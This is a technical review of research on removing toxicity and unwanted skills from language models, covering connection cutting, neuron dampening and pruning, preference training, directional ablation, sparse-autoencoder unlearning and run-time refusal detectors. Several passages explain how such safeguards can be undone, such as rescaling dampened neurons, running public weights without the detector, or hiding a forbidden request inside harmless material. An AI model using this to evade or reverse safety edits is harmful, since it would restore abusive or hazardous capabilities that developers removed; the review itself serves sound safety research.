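Researchers usually test a model for toxicity by giving it the beginnings of sentences as prompts and scoring its continuations with a classifier. The classifier is another neural network, trained on comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Many teams take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000. Its "challenge" subset has 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic continuations.

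The measured drop in toxicity depends on the classifier. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) and *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) both tested GPT-2 Medium on the challenge openings. Its toxicity score was 0.453 with Perspective, a Google service, and 0.545 with Detoxify, an open classifier. After similar training to make the model less toxic, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.208 and 0.210, so the training looks more effective when measured with Detoxify.

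*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) found a much bigger gap between two safety classifiers run on the same outputs. LlamaGuard flagged 2.2% of the continuations from Llama-3.2-3B, and PolyGuard flagged 37.8%. Their results sometimes differed even on whether an edit had helped. Beniwal and Singh suggest that PolyGuard also flags refusals and evasive answers, which LlamaGuard does not.

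Incoherent text can mislead any of these classifiers, because gibberish rarely contains a recognisable insult. With their most aggressive edit, Beniwal and Singh reduced the share of Llama's outputs that PolyGuard flagged from 39.8% to zero, but perplexity on ordinary text rose from 22 to 9,297, so the model was no longer writing English. Gibberish can also raise the score. The same setting increased the flagged share for Gemma-2-2B by 21 percentage points. When Pochinkov and Schoots accidentally broke Llama 2 by pruning it too far, its average toxicity score rose, although the share of outputs above their toxicity threshold stayed at zero.

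A toxicity score therefore means little without a measure of general performance. Perplexity on ordinary text would reveal all these collapses, but it would miss a model that works on polite text and collapses after abusive text.

### Cutting connections

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, removed connections between parts of GPT-2 Small instead of the parts themselves. Each attention head reads a running sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier parts, and they treated each term in that sum as a separate connection. Cutting the connection from head A to head B removes A's output only from what B reads, whereas ablating A removes it from what every later part reads.

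GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and a feed-forward layer. A head in layer i receives the input and the outputs of the 13 parts of every earlier layer, so it has 1 + 13(i − 1) incoming connections. Across all layers, this gives 10,440 connections into heads. Another 1,014 lead into feed-forward layers and 157 into the output, for a total of 11,611.

To choose which ones to cut, the team learned a mask, much as Csordás and colleagues did for weights. Each connection has a number w, which starts at 1, and the receiving part reads

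w × (the sender's real output) + (1 − w) × (a replacement value)

The replacement is either zero or the sender's average output. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the values of w, to minimise

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ × amount of cutting

They used 10,000 samples from the web as ordinary text. The toxic text came from posts on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board that Perspective had scored above 0.9. The penalty λ grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that reduce the behaviour and then undoes the unnecessary ones. At the end, they rounded every w to zero or one.

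The search ended with 12 cuts when the replacement values were zero and 84 when they were averages. The team compared both sets of cuts with three methods that change the weights. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Joint fine-tuning adjusts all the weights to lower the loss on ordinary text and raise it on toxic text. Gradient ascent only raises the loss on toxic text.

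| Method | Toxicity of continuations | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 5.36 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 21.34 | 15.29 | 18.42 |

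Gradient ascent destroyed GPT-2's ability to predict text. Its loss of 15.29 is worse than the loss of about 10.8 it would get by giving each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Its toxicity score is still among the best in the table.

Cutting 12 of 11,611 connections reduced toxicity by more than a quarter, with almost no other harm to the model. On the prompts that had produced the most toxic text, toxicity fell from 0.944 to 0.567. But Li and colleagues had set out to make the model bad at predicting toxic text, and it remained about as good at that as before. With 84 cuts, it improved slightly. They define a removed behaviour as one on which the model's loss is high, and by that definition neither set of cuts removed toxic generation. They also claim that the 12 cuts beat task arithmetic on every measure, but task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text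 more.

Joint fine-tuning looks clearly best apart from the last column, which shows perplexity on ordinary text that follows toxic text. There, its perplexity was about 16 times higher than the original model's. A chatbot with this problem might stop making sense as soon as a user swore at it.

The same method can remove a real skill from a much smaller network. In an appendix, the team trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits, then used 30 images of the digit 3 to learn a mask. They grouped the digits in pairs that shared an output, so the search couldn't succeed by disconnecting an output used only for 3. Cutting 400 of about 38,000 connections reduced accuracy on new 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, about what guessing would score (20%). Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%.

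A connection between two heads in a transformer doesn't correspond to any particular weight, so a developer who cuts the connection has to apply the cut each time the model runs. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the cut.

### Turning neurons down

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, started by finding neurons that detect toxic text. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments through a model and recorded each neuron's highest response to each comment. They scored each neuron by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher response than a randomly chosen harmless one. This is 0.5 for a neuron that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect detector.

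In an earlier study, some of the same researchers made models write about a concept by holding the neurons that best detected it at a high value. Setting those neurons to zero did not remove the concept. Suau and colleagues investigated why, using MPT-7B, a model with seven billion weights.

| Intervention on MPT-7B | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity (5.98 when intact) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the best number of top detectors to zero | 1.1 times | +0.06 |
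| Set every detector above 0.5 to zero | Not reported | Above 1,000 |
| Halve the best number of top detectors | 2.3 times | +0.92 |
| Scale down every detector above 0.5 by the same factor | Not reported | Above 1,000 |
| Scale down every detector above 0.5 in proportion to its score | 1.8 times | +0.34 |

Setting only a few neurons to zero barely reduced toxicity, and zeroing more than about 2,000 raised perplexity and started to raise toxicity as well. When the team halved the neurons' outputs instead, they could alter about 4,000 before this became a problem. They think a neuron at half strength still passes on information that later layers need. Altering random neurons raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, so the choice of neurons mattered.

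Their preferred method multiplies each neuron's response by

1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its response, one with 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect detector keeps none. Neurons at or below 0.5 are unchanged. This means nobody has to decide how many neurons to alter. The method probably works because most neurons above 0.5 are only slightly better than chance, and most of their activity is related to something else. Scaling all of them down by the same factor ruined the model, so preserving the responses of weak detectors seems to matter more than preserving those of strong ones.

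In seven models with 1.5 to 40 billion weights, proportional dampening reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. Human judges also found the continuations about half as toxic. Perplexity fell by about one point in GPT2-XL, rose by two in Llama 2, and rose by less than one in the other five. Average scores on five common-sense tests fell by at most 2.4 points.

In some models, however, zeroing reduces toxicity more than dampening does. In Mistral-7B, zeroing lowered the toxicity score from 0.380 to 0.103, compared with 0.173 for dampening, and raised perplexity less. In Llama 2, zeroing lowered the score from 0.379 to 0.131, compared with 0.218 for dampening, at nearly the same perplexity, but it also lowered the score on common-sense tests by four points. Suau and colleagues suspect that the gated feed-forward layers in these two models are responsible. Most current open models have such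 layers, so zeroing may be the worse choice mainly in older designs.

The team also gave Falcon-7B-instruct instructions to be toxic. Dampening halved its toxicity on average, but failed against a few instructions that told the model to be unethical and foolish. The comments used to find the neurons were examples of rudeness and may not have covered those qualities.

A developer can build the dampening into the model by multiplying the neuron's input weights by the same factor. Anyone who downloads the model then gets the dampening too, unlike a cut between two heads. But a row of halved weights still contains the original pattern, so anyone who worked out the factor could restore the original weights, which they couldn't do from a row of zeros.

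### Pruning neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the neurons that were more active on toxic comments than on civil ones. In GPT-2 Large they removed attention neurons, 0.5% at a time, until perplexity had risen by 0.5. They stopped there because task arithmetic had raised perplexity by the same amount when another team tested it on the same model. By then they had removed 6.5% of the attention neurons, or about 3,000.

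| GPT-2 Large | Toxic comments | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before task arithmetic | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| After task arithmetic | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Before pruning | 3.5% | 0.08 | 18.0 |
| After pruning | 0.3% | 0.02 | 18.5 |

The two "before" rows differ even though they describe the same intact model. Pochinkov and Schoots copied the task arithmetic figures from the earlier paper and couldn't reproduce its "before" figures, partly because that paper didn't specify how much text it had used to measure perplexity. The "after" rows are therefore not directly comparable. Each percentage comes from 1,000 comments, so pruning left three toxic comments and task arithmetic left eight, a difference that could easily be chance. Relative to each method's own starting point, pruning removed more of the toxic comments and task arithmetic reduced average toxicity by more,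 so the fair conclusion is a draw.

For Llama 2 7B, Pochinkov and Schoots removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in one step, about 2,400 in all. The share of toxic comments fell from 1.5% to zero, while perplexity rose from 7.90 to 7.94 and the MMLU score fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. These performance losses are very small, but the model wasn't very toxic to begin with. The opening used for GPT-2, "I don't care if this is controversial", produced toxic comments less than 1% of the time, so the researchers switched to "I swear, I just don't know if". Neither opening asks for abuse, and a model that behaves well after one mild sentence may not behave well after the challenge openings. The model also collapsed after a second step of the same size, so the margin for error was small.

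### What preference training changes

Developers more often reduce toxicity by training. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of continuations of the same text, one that people would prefer and one that they wouldn't. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(β × (r₊ − r₋))

where r₊ is the logarithm of how much more probable the preferred continuation has become since training began, r₋ is the same quantity for the other continuation, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model moves towards the preferred text and away from the alternative.

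Lee and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, then examined what had changed inside the model. They had already trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the final running vector, and found the feed-forward neurons whose output columns pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons promote swear words and insults. Subtracting a scaled copy of one neuron's output column from the final vector lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305.

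DPO lowered toxicity to 0.208 but barely changed any weight, including those of the toxic neurons. Small changes throughout the earlier layers had shifted the running vector so that it activated those neurons less strongly. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input rows of seven toxic neurons by ten, toxicity went back up to 0.458 and perplexity didn't get worse. They conclude that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

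Yang and colleagues tested in four models whether DPO works by suppressing a few toxic neurons. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO, then measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced.

| Model | Share of DPO's reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% |

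The rest came from small shifts in a vast number of neurons. Neurons whose output columns point towards toxicity became less active, and those whose columns point away from it became more active. Slightly more than half of all feed-forward neurons shifted in the helpful direction, and the others in the harmful one. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, they matched or came close to DPO's result in Llama and Gemma and beat it in the other two models.

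They could also imitate DPO without training. They took the 55% of Llama's neurons most closely aligned with the probe and changed each one's activation by 1% in the appropriate direction. Toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as with DPO, but the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences became less like the real ones, with a word-overlap score of 0.196 instead of 0.225.

Both teams can be right. A neuron that restores toxicity at ten times its normal strength can clearly produce it, but quietening that neuron may not be why toxicity fell. Antverg and Belinkov found a similar mismatch with grammatical gender, where shifting neurons changed a model's output but zeroing them didn't. Yang and colleagues also moved the toxic neurons only as far as DPO had, which was often a short distance. Their result shows that DPO doesn't rely on these neurons, but deleting them might still have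 a larger effect.

### Where toxicity is located

Beniwal and Singh looked for toxicity in five newer models with one to three billion weights. They compared each layer's average activations on toxic and neutral text and added up the differences. In Qwen2.5, the differences were mainly in early feed-forward layers. In Phi-2 and Gemma, the early attention layers also showed large differences, as did Gemma's late attention layers. A second measure, based on gradients, pointed to early layers in TinyLlama and to layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. They write in the abstract that toxicity is mainly in early feed-forward layers, but conclude in the body of the paper that it is dispersed and hard to localize.

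These measures show only which layers respond differently to toxic text, so Beniwal and Singh also edited the layers they had picked. For each one they replaced the output weights W with

W − s × (d tᵀ) / ‖t‖²

where t is the layer's average input on toxic text, d is the direction that separates toxic from neutral text, and s is the strength of the edit. An input that resembles t loses s × d from its output, and an input at right angles to t loses nothing.

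| Model | Layers edited | Strength | Flagged by PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2 | 28.2% to 24.8% | 29.9 to 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 5 | 37.8% to 32.2% | 22.2 to 24.8 |
| TinyLlama | 10 | 2 | 44.6% to 29.8% | 17.6 to 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 5 | 44.8% to 38.2% | 18.2 to 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20 | 39.8% to 0.0% | 22.2 to 9,297 |

All these edits changed feed-forward layers. At a strength of 20 in ten layers, perplexity also reached 40,060 in Phi-2 and 1,745 in Gemma. Beniwal and Singh recommend a strength of 1 to 5 in three to five layers. At those settings the benefits are modest, and some may be noise, since the unedited Llama scored 37.8% in one comparison and 39.8% in another. Editing attention layers instead of feed-forward layers made TinyLlama and Llama more toxic, according to PolyGuard.

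The edit may be fragile because its main assumption, that inputs from neutral text are nearly at right angles to t, is doubtful. The neutral sentences were polite paraphrases of the toxic ones, so the average inputs for the two sets are likely to be very similar. A strong edit would then alter the output for almost any English sentence.

The paper also tests a gentler approach, which scales down the output of the selected layers while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. In Llama-3.2-3B, strong scaling of feed-forward layers raised perplexity on one dataset from 13 to 135, and moderate scaling raised it to 22. Adaptive scaling, which suppresses some layers more than others, raised perplexity from 14 to 139 in Beniwal and Singh's own figures, although they write that it reliably avoids this problem.

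### Comparing the units

| Method | Model | What it changed | Toxicity before and after | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections (Li and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | 12 of 11,611 connections | 0.453 to 0.328 | +2% |
| Cutting connections (Li and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | 84 of 11,611 connections | 0.453 to 0.280 | −8% |
| Dampening neurons (Suau and colleagues) | Mistral-7B | Every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 | 0.380 to 0.173 | +12% |
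| Zeroing neurons (Suau and colleagues) | Mistral-7B | A tuned number of top detectors | 0.380 to 0.103 | +9% |
| Pruning neurons (Pochinkov and Schoots) | GPT-2 Large | About 3,000 attention neurons | 3.5% to 0.3% | +3% |
| Pruning neurons (Pochinkov and Schoots) | Llama 2 7B | About 2,400 neurons of both kinds | 1.5% to 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Editing layers (Beniwal and Singh) | TinyLlama | 10 feed-forward layers | 44.6% to 29.8% | +11% |
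| Preference training (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-2 Medium | All weights, very slightly | 0.453 to 0.208 | +8% |

This table can't be used to rank the units because its figures aren't comparable. The percentages are shares of outputs that a classifier flagged, while the decimals are toxicity scores on openings of very different severity. Even the two scores of 0.453 come from different models, openings and classifiers. The largest reductions came from pruning, which also had the mildest test.

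Two of the teams compared their method with task arithmetic on a version of GPT-2, so their results can be roughly compared. Cutting 12 connections gave slightly lower toxicity than task arithmetic with less loss of performance on other text, and pruning attention neurons roughly matched task arithmetic. So there is no good evidence that removing either neurons or connections is better for making a model less toxic. Cutting connections allows a much smaller change, which is useful to someone studying how the model works. A developer who plans to publish the weights would find pruning neurons more useful, because the change is made in the weights themselves.

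### A skill or a tendency

These methods could be removing the ability to write abuse or only the tendency to do so. Cloud and colleagues call the first a capability and the second a disposition. Most toxicity scores don't distinguish between them because they only measure how a model continues a given opening. Similarly, the swearing test used by Bair and colleagues counted swear words without checking whether the model could still produce them.

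It is fairly clear that preference training left GPT-2 Medium able to produce toxic text, because strengthening seven neurons was enough to bring the behaviour back. Cutting 12 connections also seems to have changed the model's tendency to produce such text, not its ability, because it could still predict abusive posts nearly as well as before.

Dampening went further. It raised the perplexity of toxic text by a median of 193 points across several models and types of abuse, but hardly changed the perplexity of ordinary text. The models became much worse at predicting abuse, which is at least a partial loss of ability. They could still be abusive when told to be, but were so less often. Pruning may have removed some ability too, but its tests used only one mild opening per model, so they give little idea of what the models would write on request.

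It may not be possible to completely remove a model's ability to write toxic text without seriously damaging its other abilities. Writing an insult takes little more than ordinary English and knowing what people find hurtful, and a model needs both for harmless purposes. Reducing the model's tendency to write toxic text is enough for a developer whose chatbot occasionally swears at customers, but not for one worried about deliberate misuse.

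The developer also needs the model to recognise abuse. A model that can't is no use for moderating a forum and may respond badly to a user who describes being threatened. Suau and colleagues chose neurons because they detect toxic text, so silencing them could plausibly weaken recognition, although other neurons may carry the same information. Li and colleagues came closest to checking for this damage when they measured loss on ordinary text that followed toxic text. Their cuts did not worsen that loss, but the test did not measure whether the model could still recognise the abuse.

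A direct test would be to have the model label comments as abusive or civil before and after the edit. None of these teams included this test in its main evaluation. The retain set should also contain text that mentions abuse for a good reason, such as news reports about harassment and moderators' explanations of their decisions. The civil comments and Wikipedia articles in these experiments were mostly polite. If the retain set contains only polite text, nothing in it would lead the selection method to spare the neurons that recognise abuse.

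## Removing directions and blocking a skill at run time

Removing whole neurons can fail to separate two skills that depend on different combinations of the same neurons, as in the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied. Researchers call such a combination a direction. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) give this overlap, called superposition, as a reason that searches for the neurons behind one language can be unreliable.

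### Projecting out a direction

A common way to find a direction, which *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes, is to average the running vector over texts that show a behaviour, subtract the average over texts that don't, and scale the result to length 1. Directional ablation then removes this direction, d, from a running vector x:

x′ = x − (d·x) d

The product d·x measures how much of d the vector contains, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

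Suppose the running vector has only two coordinates. An unwanted skill lies along d = (0.6, 0.8), and a wanted one lies at right angles to it, along e = (0.8, −0.6). The vector x = (2, 1) contains two units of d and one unit of e. Removing d gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which is exactly one unit of e. Zeroing the first coordinate instead gives (0, 1), which contains 0.8 units of d and −0.6 units of e, so part of the unwanted skill remains and the wanted one is reversed.

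The two directions may not be at right angles. *Hidden, not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that if the cosine of the angle between them is ρ, removing one leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. That is 64% when ρ is 0.6, and nothing when the directions are opposite. A slanted projection can remove one direction and preserve the other in full, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 but about 7 when ρ is 0.99, so closely related skills are difficult to separate this way.

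Experimenters usually remove the direction at every layer, because later layers can otherwise add it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this at all 80 layers of a language model to suppress an unwanted way of responding. In two runs of 50 completions, the behaviour survived in nine and five completions, respectively. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most completions but preserved the behaviour, so most, but not all, of the behaviour depended on the chosen direction.

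### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, like the one Sun and colleagues used to make their map, rewrites a running vector as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Each feature is a direction, and its activation is how much of that direction is in the sum.

Deng and colleagues used such features to remove languages from Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran translations of the same sentences through each model and scored every feature by its average activation in one language minus its average in the others. Ablating the top two features for a language raised the loss on that language far more than on the rest. In some layers, ablating two French features together raised the loss on French more than the two separate ablations combined. But in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and the loss on Spanish rose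 too. Languages are also unusually easy to remove, because translations provide forget and retain sets that differ little except in language.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which left 172 for the first model.

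One feature responded to text about natural selection and selective pressure. When this feature was set to zero, the model still gave the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats a probability above 0.99. It switched to a wrong answer, also with a probability above 0.99, only when the feature was forced to about −18. The model evidently didn't need this feature to answer the question, and the large negative value pushed it to a wrong answer rather than removing its knowledge. Antverg and Belinkov saw the same pattern of results with grammatical gender.

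To cover more of the subject, Farrell and colleagues discarded features often active on ordinary text and, from the rest, chose those most often active on hazardous text. Forcing 10 to 20 of these features to negative values made the second model lose a good share of its correct answers. For the same amount of forgetting, this method lowered accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU, the method that scrambles internal vectors, but raised loss on web text less.

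They also tested whether the features' specific directions mattered or whether the features only detected biology. Whenever a chosen feature became active, they pushed the running vector along a random feature's direction instead. This worked much less well in the second model, so the specific directions mattered there. It worked just as well in the first model, which suggests that its features were only detecting biology and that any large disturbance would have spoiled the answer.

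A feature that is more active on the forget set can still be a bad direction to project out. Feature activations are never negative, but a vector can have a negative component along the feature's direction, and projection removes that too. If a forget text's vector has a component of 1 along the direction and a retain text's has −2, the feature is active only on the forget text, but projection removes four times as much squared length from the retain text. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found this mismatch in a real model at two of the three generation stages it examined. Measuring the projection on both the forget and retain sets before removing the direction would reveal the problem.

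### Neuron Adjust

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, targeted whole skills. In Gemma-2b they found neurons that respond to both programming keywords and numbers, so deleting them would damage both coding and mathematics. Their first method, Neuron Adjust, keeps such neurons but changes their pre-activations (their values before the function f) when those values look typical of the unwanted skill.

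1. Run the model on the forget set and the retain set. For each neuron, record the mean and standard deviation of its pre-activation on each, μ_f and σ_f for the forget set and μ_r and σ_r for the retain set.
2. Select the neurons with the largest μ_f − μ_r. The experiments on code and mathematics used the top 0.5%, 1.5% or 3%.
3. While the model is running, take each selected neuron's current value v and calculate its probability density under two normal distributions with those means and standard deviations. Call the results p_f and p_r.
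4. If p_f is no larger than p_r, leave v alone. Otherwise, with probability p_f/(p_f + p_r), replace it with

new value = μ_r − σ_r × (v − μ_f)/σ_f

Suppose a neuron's values have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on the forget set, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on the retain set. If v is 5, p_f is 0.242 and p_r is 0.027, so the neuron's value changes with a probability of 90%. Because 5 is one standard deviation above the forget mean, the new value is one standard deviation below the retain mean, or −1. Li, Sun and Weng flip the sign of the deviation as an extra penalty on values typical of the unwanted skill.

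### Key Space Detection

Neuron Adjust treats each neuron separately, so it can alter a few neurons on an input unrelated to the unwanted skill. The second method, Key Space Detection, uses the activations of all the neurons in a feed-forward layer together. These activations form the key vector, which has 14,336 numbers in Llama-3-8B.

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the key vector at the last token of each query.
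2. Calculate the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each neuron i.
3. Define a box that contains every vector whose values all lie between μᵢ − ασᵢ and μᵢ + ασᵢ.
4. At each step of generation, check whether the current key vector is inside the box. If it is, stop and replace the output with "Your query is not valid."

The constant α sets the size of the box. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box built from school mathematics problems contained nearly all of those problems once α reached 15. It contained no coding problems until α passed 20. These limits are very wide, but a vector is outside the box if even one of its 14,336 values falls outside them. Li, Sun and Weng haven't found an automatic way to choose α. In their experiments, they set it so that the model forgot at least as much as it did with Neuron Adjust.

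### Results on code, mathematics and languages

They tested both methods on Gemma-2b, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, using MBPP for Python and GSM8K for mathematics. They built each method from the training problems and measured forgetting on the test problems. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so the scores will look somewhat better than those of a typical run.

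Adjusting more neurons removed more of the target skill, with little effect on MMLU and a slight loss of coding ability when mathematics was the target. Key Space Detection did better, removing over 80% of the target score and less than 10% of the other scores on most tasks. In Llama-3-70B, using one box for each skill blocked both skills at once.

| Test | Original | Both skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
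| GSM8K (mathematics) | 47.5% | 8.1% |
| MBPP (Python) | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| MBPP+ (Python, stricter checks) | 51.1% | 0.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9% | 64.8% |

Li, Sun and Weng also tried the selective pruning of Pochinkov and Schoots. It removed mathematics and spared coding, but when they tried to remove coding and spare mathematics, pruning as little as 0.01% of the neurons made the models produce nonsense. They attribute this to neurons that coding and mathematics share. But 0.01% of Llama-3-8B's neurons is about 46, so the pruning may instead have hit a few neurons with enormous activations, as seems to have happened to Pochinkov and Schoots in Llama 2.

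*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* tested language removal on Llama-3-8B using MLQA, a set of reading questions in seven languages. Neuron Adjust worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also seriously damaged performance in at least one other language. Key Space Detection lowered the score in the removed language by over 60% in most cases and scores in the other languages by less than 12%, according to the paper's project page.

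After each of these removals, MMLU scores fell by less than 5%. MMLU is in English, so a model that had lost its English could not have kept its score. Neuron Adjust's apparent removal of English must therefore have disrupted something much narrower, perhaps the handling of MLQA's passages.

### Removal or refusal

Key Space Detection attaches a detector to an unchanged model, so it blocks a skill without removing it. A refusal scores zero on MBPP whether or not the model can program. By the paper's account of the method's cost, the check needs only the last feed-forward layer, so the model has done nearly all its work on the next token before the detector can trigger a refusal. The remaining 8.1% on GSM8K is about what one would see if the detector missed one problem in six and the model solved those as well as ever, so it probably doesn't reflect weakened mathematical ability.

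Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, make this logic explicit. Their system, ARIA, feeds the activations of sparse-autoencoder features into a simple classifier and answers "I don't know" when the classifier recognises a forbidden subject. Provided that this answer reveals nothing, they prove that

average leakage ≤ share of forbidden inputs missed × worst possible leakage

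average damage ≤ share of harmless inputs flagged × worst possible damage

The method therefore works only as well as its detector. On questions about cyberattacks, ARIA lowered the accuracy of two small models from about 32% to 0%. Guessing would score far higher, which suggests that the models were refusing to answer.

The main thing to test is therefore what the detector has learned to recognise. Li, Duan and colleagues traced some of ARIA's false alarms to a feature that responds to openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set but have nothing to do with cybersecurity. The boxes of Li, Sun and Weng could have the same flaw. They were built from one set of problems and tested on more from the same set, and MBPP+ keeps the same kinds of request while adding stricter checks on the programs. A box that recognised the layout of MBPP prompts would therefore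 score just as well as one that recognised programming. Asking for the same programs in ordinary conversation would show which of these a box recognises.

Inputs that mix skills are a harder case, and Li, Sun and Weng report no test of them. Suppose a user asks for a history essay followed by a short Python script. If the key vector enters the box when the model reaches the script, the error message replaces the whole output and the user loses the essay too. If the history text moves the vector outside the box on even one neuron, the model writes the script at full quality. Context can shift activations this way. Deng and colleagues found that putting Spanish text before a French noun weakened the French features on that noun and strengthened the Spanish ones. Neuron Adjust would probably fail more gradually, degrading the essay and the script to different extents.

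An attacker could try to exploit this by hiding a forbidden request in harmless material. ARIA withstood rewritten prompts and up to 64 attempts at each question, with accuracy never above 0.25%, so a good detector can be hard to fool. But those prompts mostly reworded or rearranged the same questions. A harder test would use paired queries like those of Hu and colleagues, which combine something forbidden with something permitted.

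### Changing the weights or the running model

A detector can work well for a company that runs the model on its own servers. Users have no access to the code, the model behaves as before on inputs the detector doesn't flag, and the company can change the threshold or switch the detector off at any time. Li, Sun and Weng needed less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor to set up their methods for Llama-3-8B. A detector can also serve as a second safeguard for an edited model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes refusing risky queries because a model may retain partial information after unlearning.

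These advantages disappear once the weights are public. Anyone can run the model without the detector and get the whole skill back, with no training or clever prompts. ARIA also survived further training of the underlying model, but only because the testers left the detector attached. Neuron Adjust has the same weakness, as does the method of Farrell and colleagues, who forced features to negative values and acknowledge that the original knowledge remains in the weights.

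Directional ablation is different because a developer can build it into the weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, including the one that produces the starting vectors, *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) gives the edit

W′ = W − d (dᵀW)

where dᵀ is d written as a row. No layer can then write anything along d, and the published file contains no separate component to delete. Unlike the dampened toxic neurons, which an attacker can scale back up, the edited matrix doesn't contain the part that was removed.

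Sparse-autoencoder features can also guide a permanent change. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) selects features that are more active on hazardous text than on related harmless text. It then trains small additions to the weights that lower those features' activations on hazardous text while keeping the running vectors on harmless text close to the original ones. Its results for hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B follow.

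| Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

After correcting for guessing, CRISP removed 86% of the measured hazardous knowledge and RMU removed 78%. CRISP also did less harm to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. It clearly improved on the results Farrell and colleagues got by forcing features to negative values, although the model still wrote noticeably worse on biological topics. Ashuach and colleagues say that some information may remain and that they haven't established whether an attacker could extract it.

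That caution is justified, because changing the weights can hide a skill without removing it. Samanta and colleagues trained tiny networks to remove one feature from their output, adjusting only the weights after the internal vector. The AUROC for detecting the feature from the output fell from 0.853 to 0.504, which is almost chance. Restoring one number, the constant added to that output, brought it back to 0.820. When they let training change the internal vector as well, restoring the constant no longer brought the feature back, although more flexible classifiers could still find traces of it. A developer releasing weights therefore needs an edit that changes what the model computes internally, and should check it with relearning tests, since outsiders can train the model too.

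## Testing whether the skill is gone

A model that scores 2% on a coding test after a cut may have lost the ability to program, or only the ability to present an answer in the form the test accepts. The cut may also have removed one step of a process whose other steps are intact, so a small change elsewhere would bring the skill back. Adjusting four attention heads in GPT-2 Medium nearly doubled its accuracy on the colour task. Backup units, which can take over from deleted ones, pose a similar risk because they may need only a little training to do the job well.

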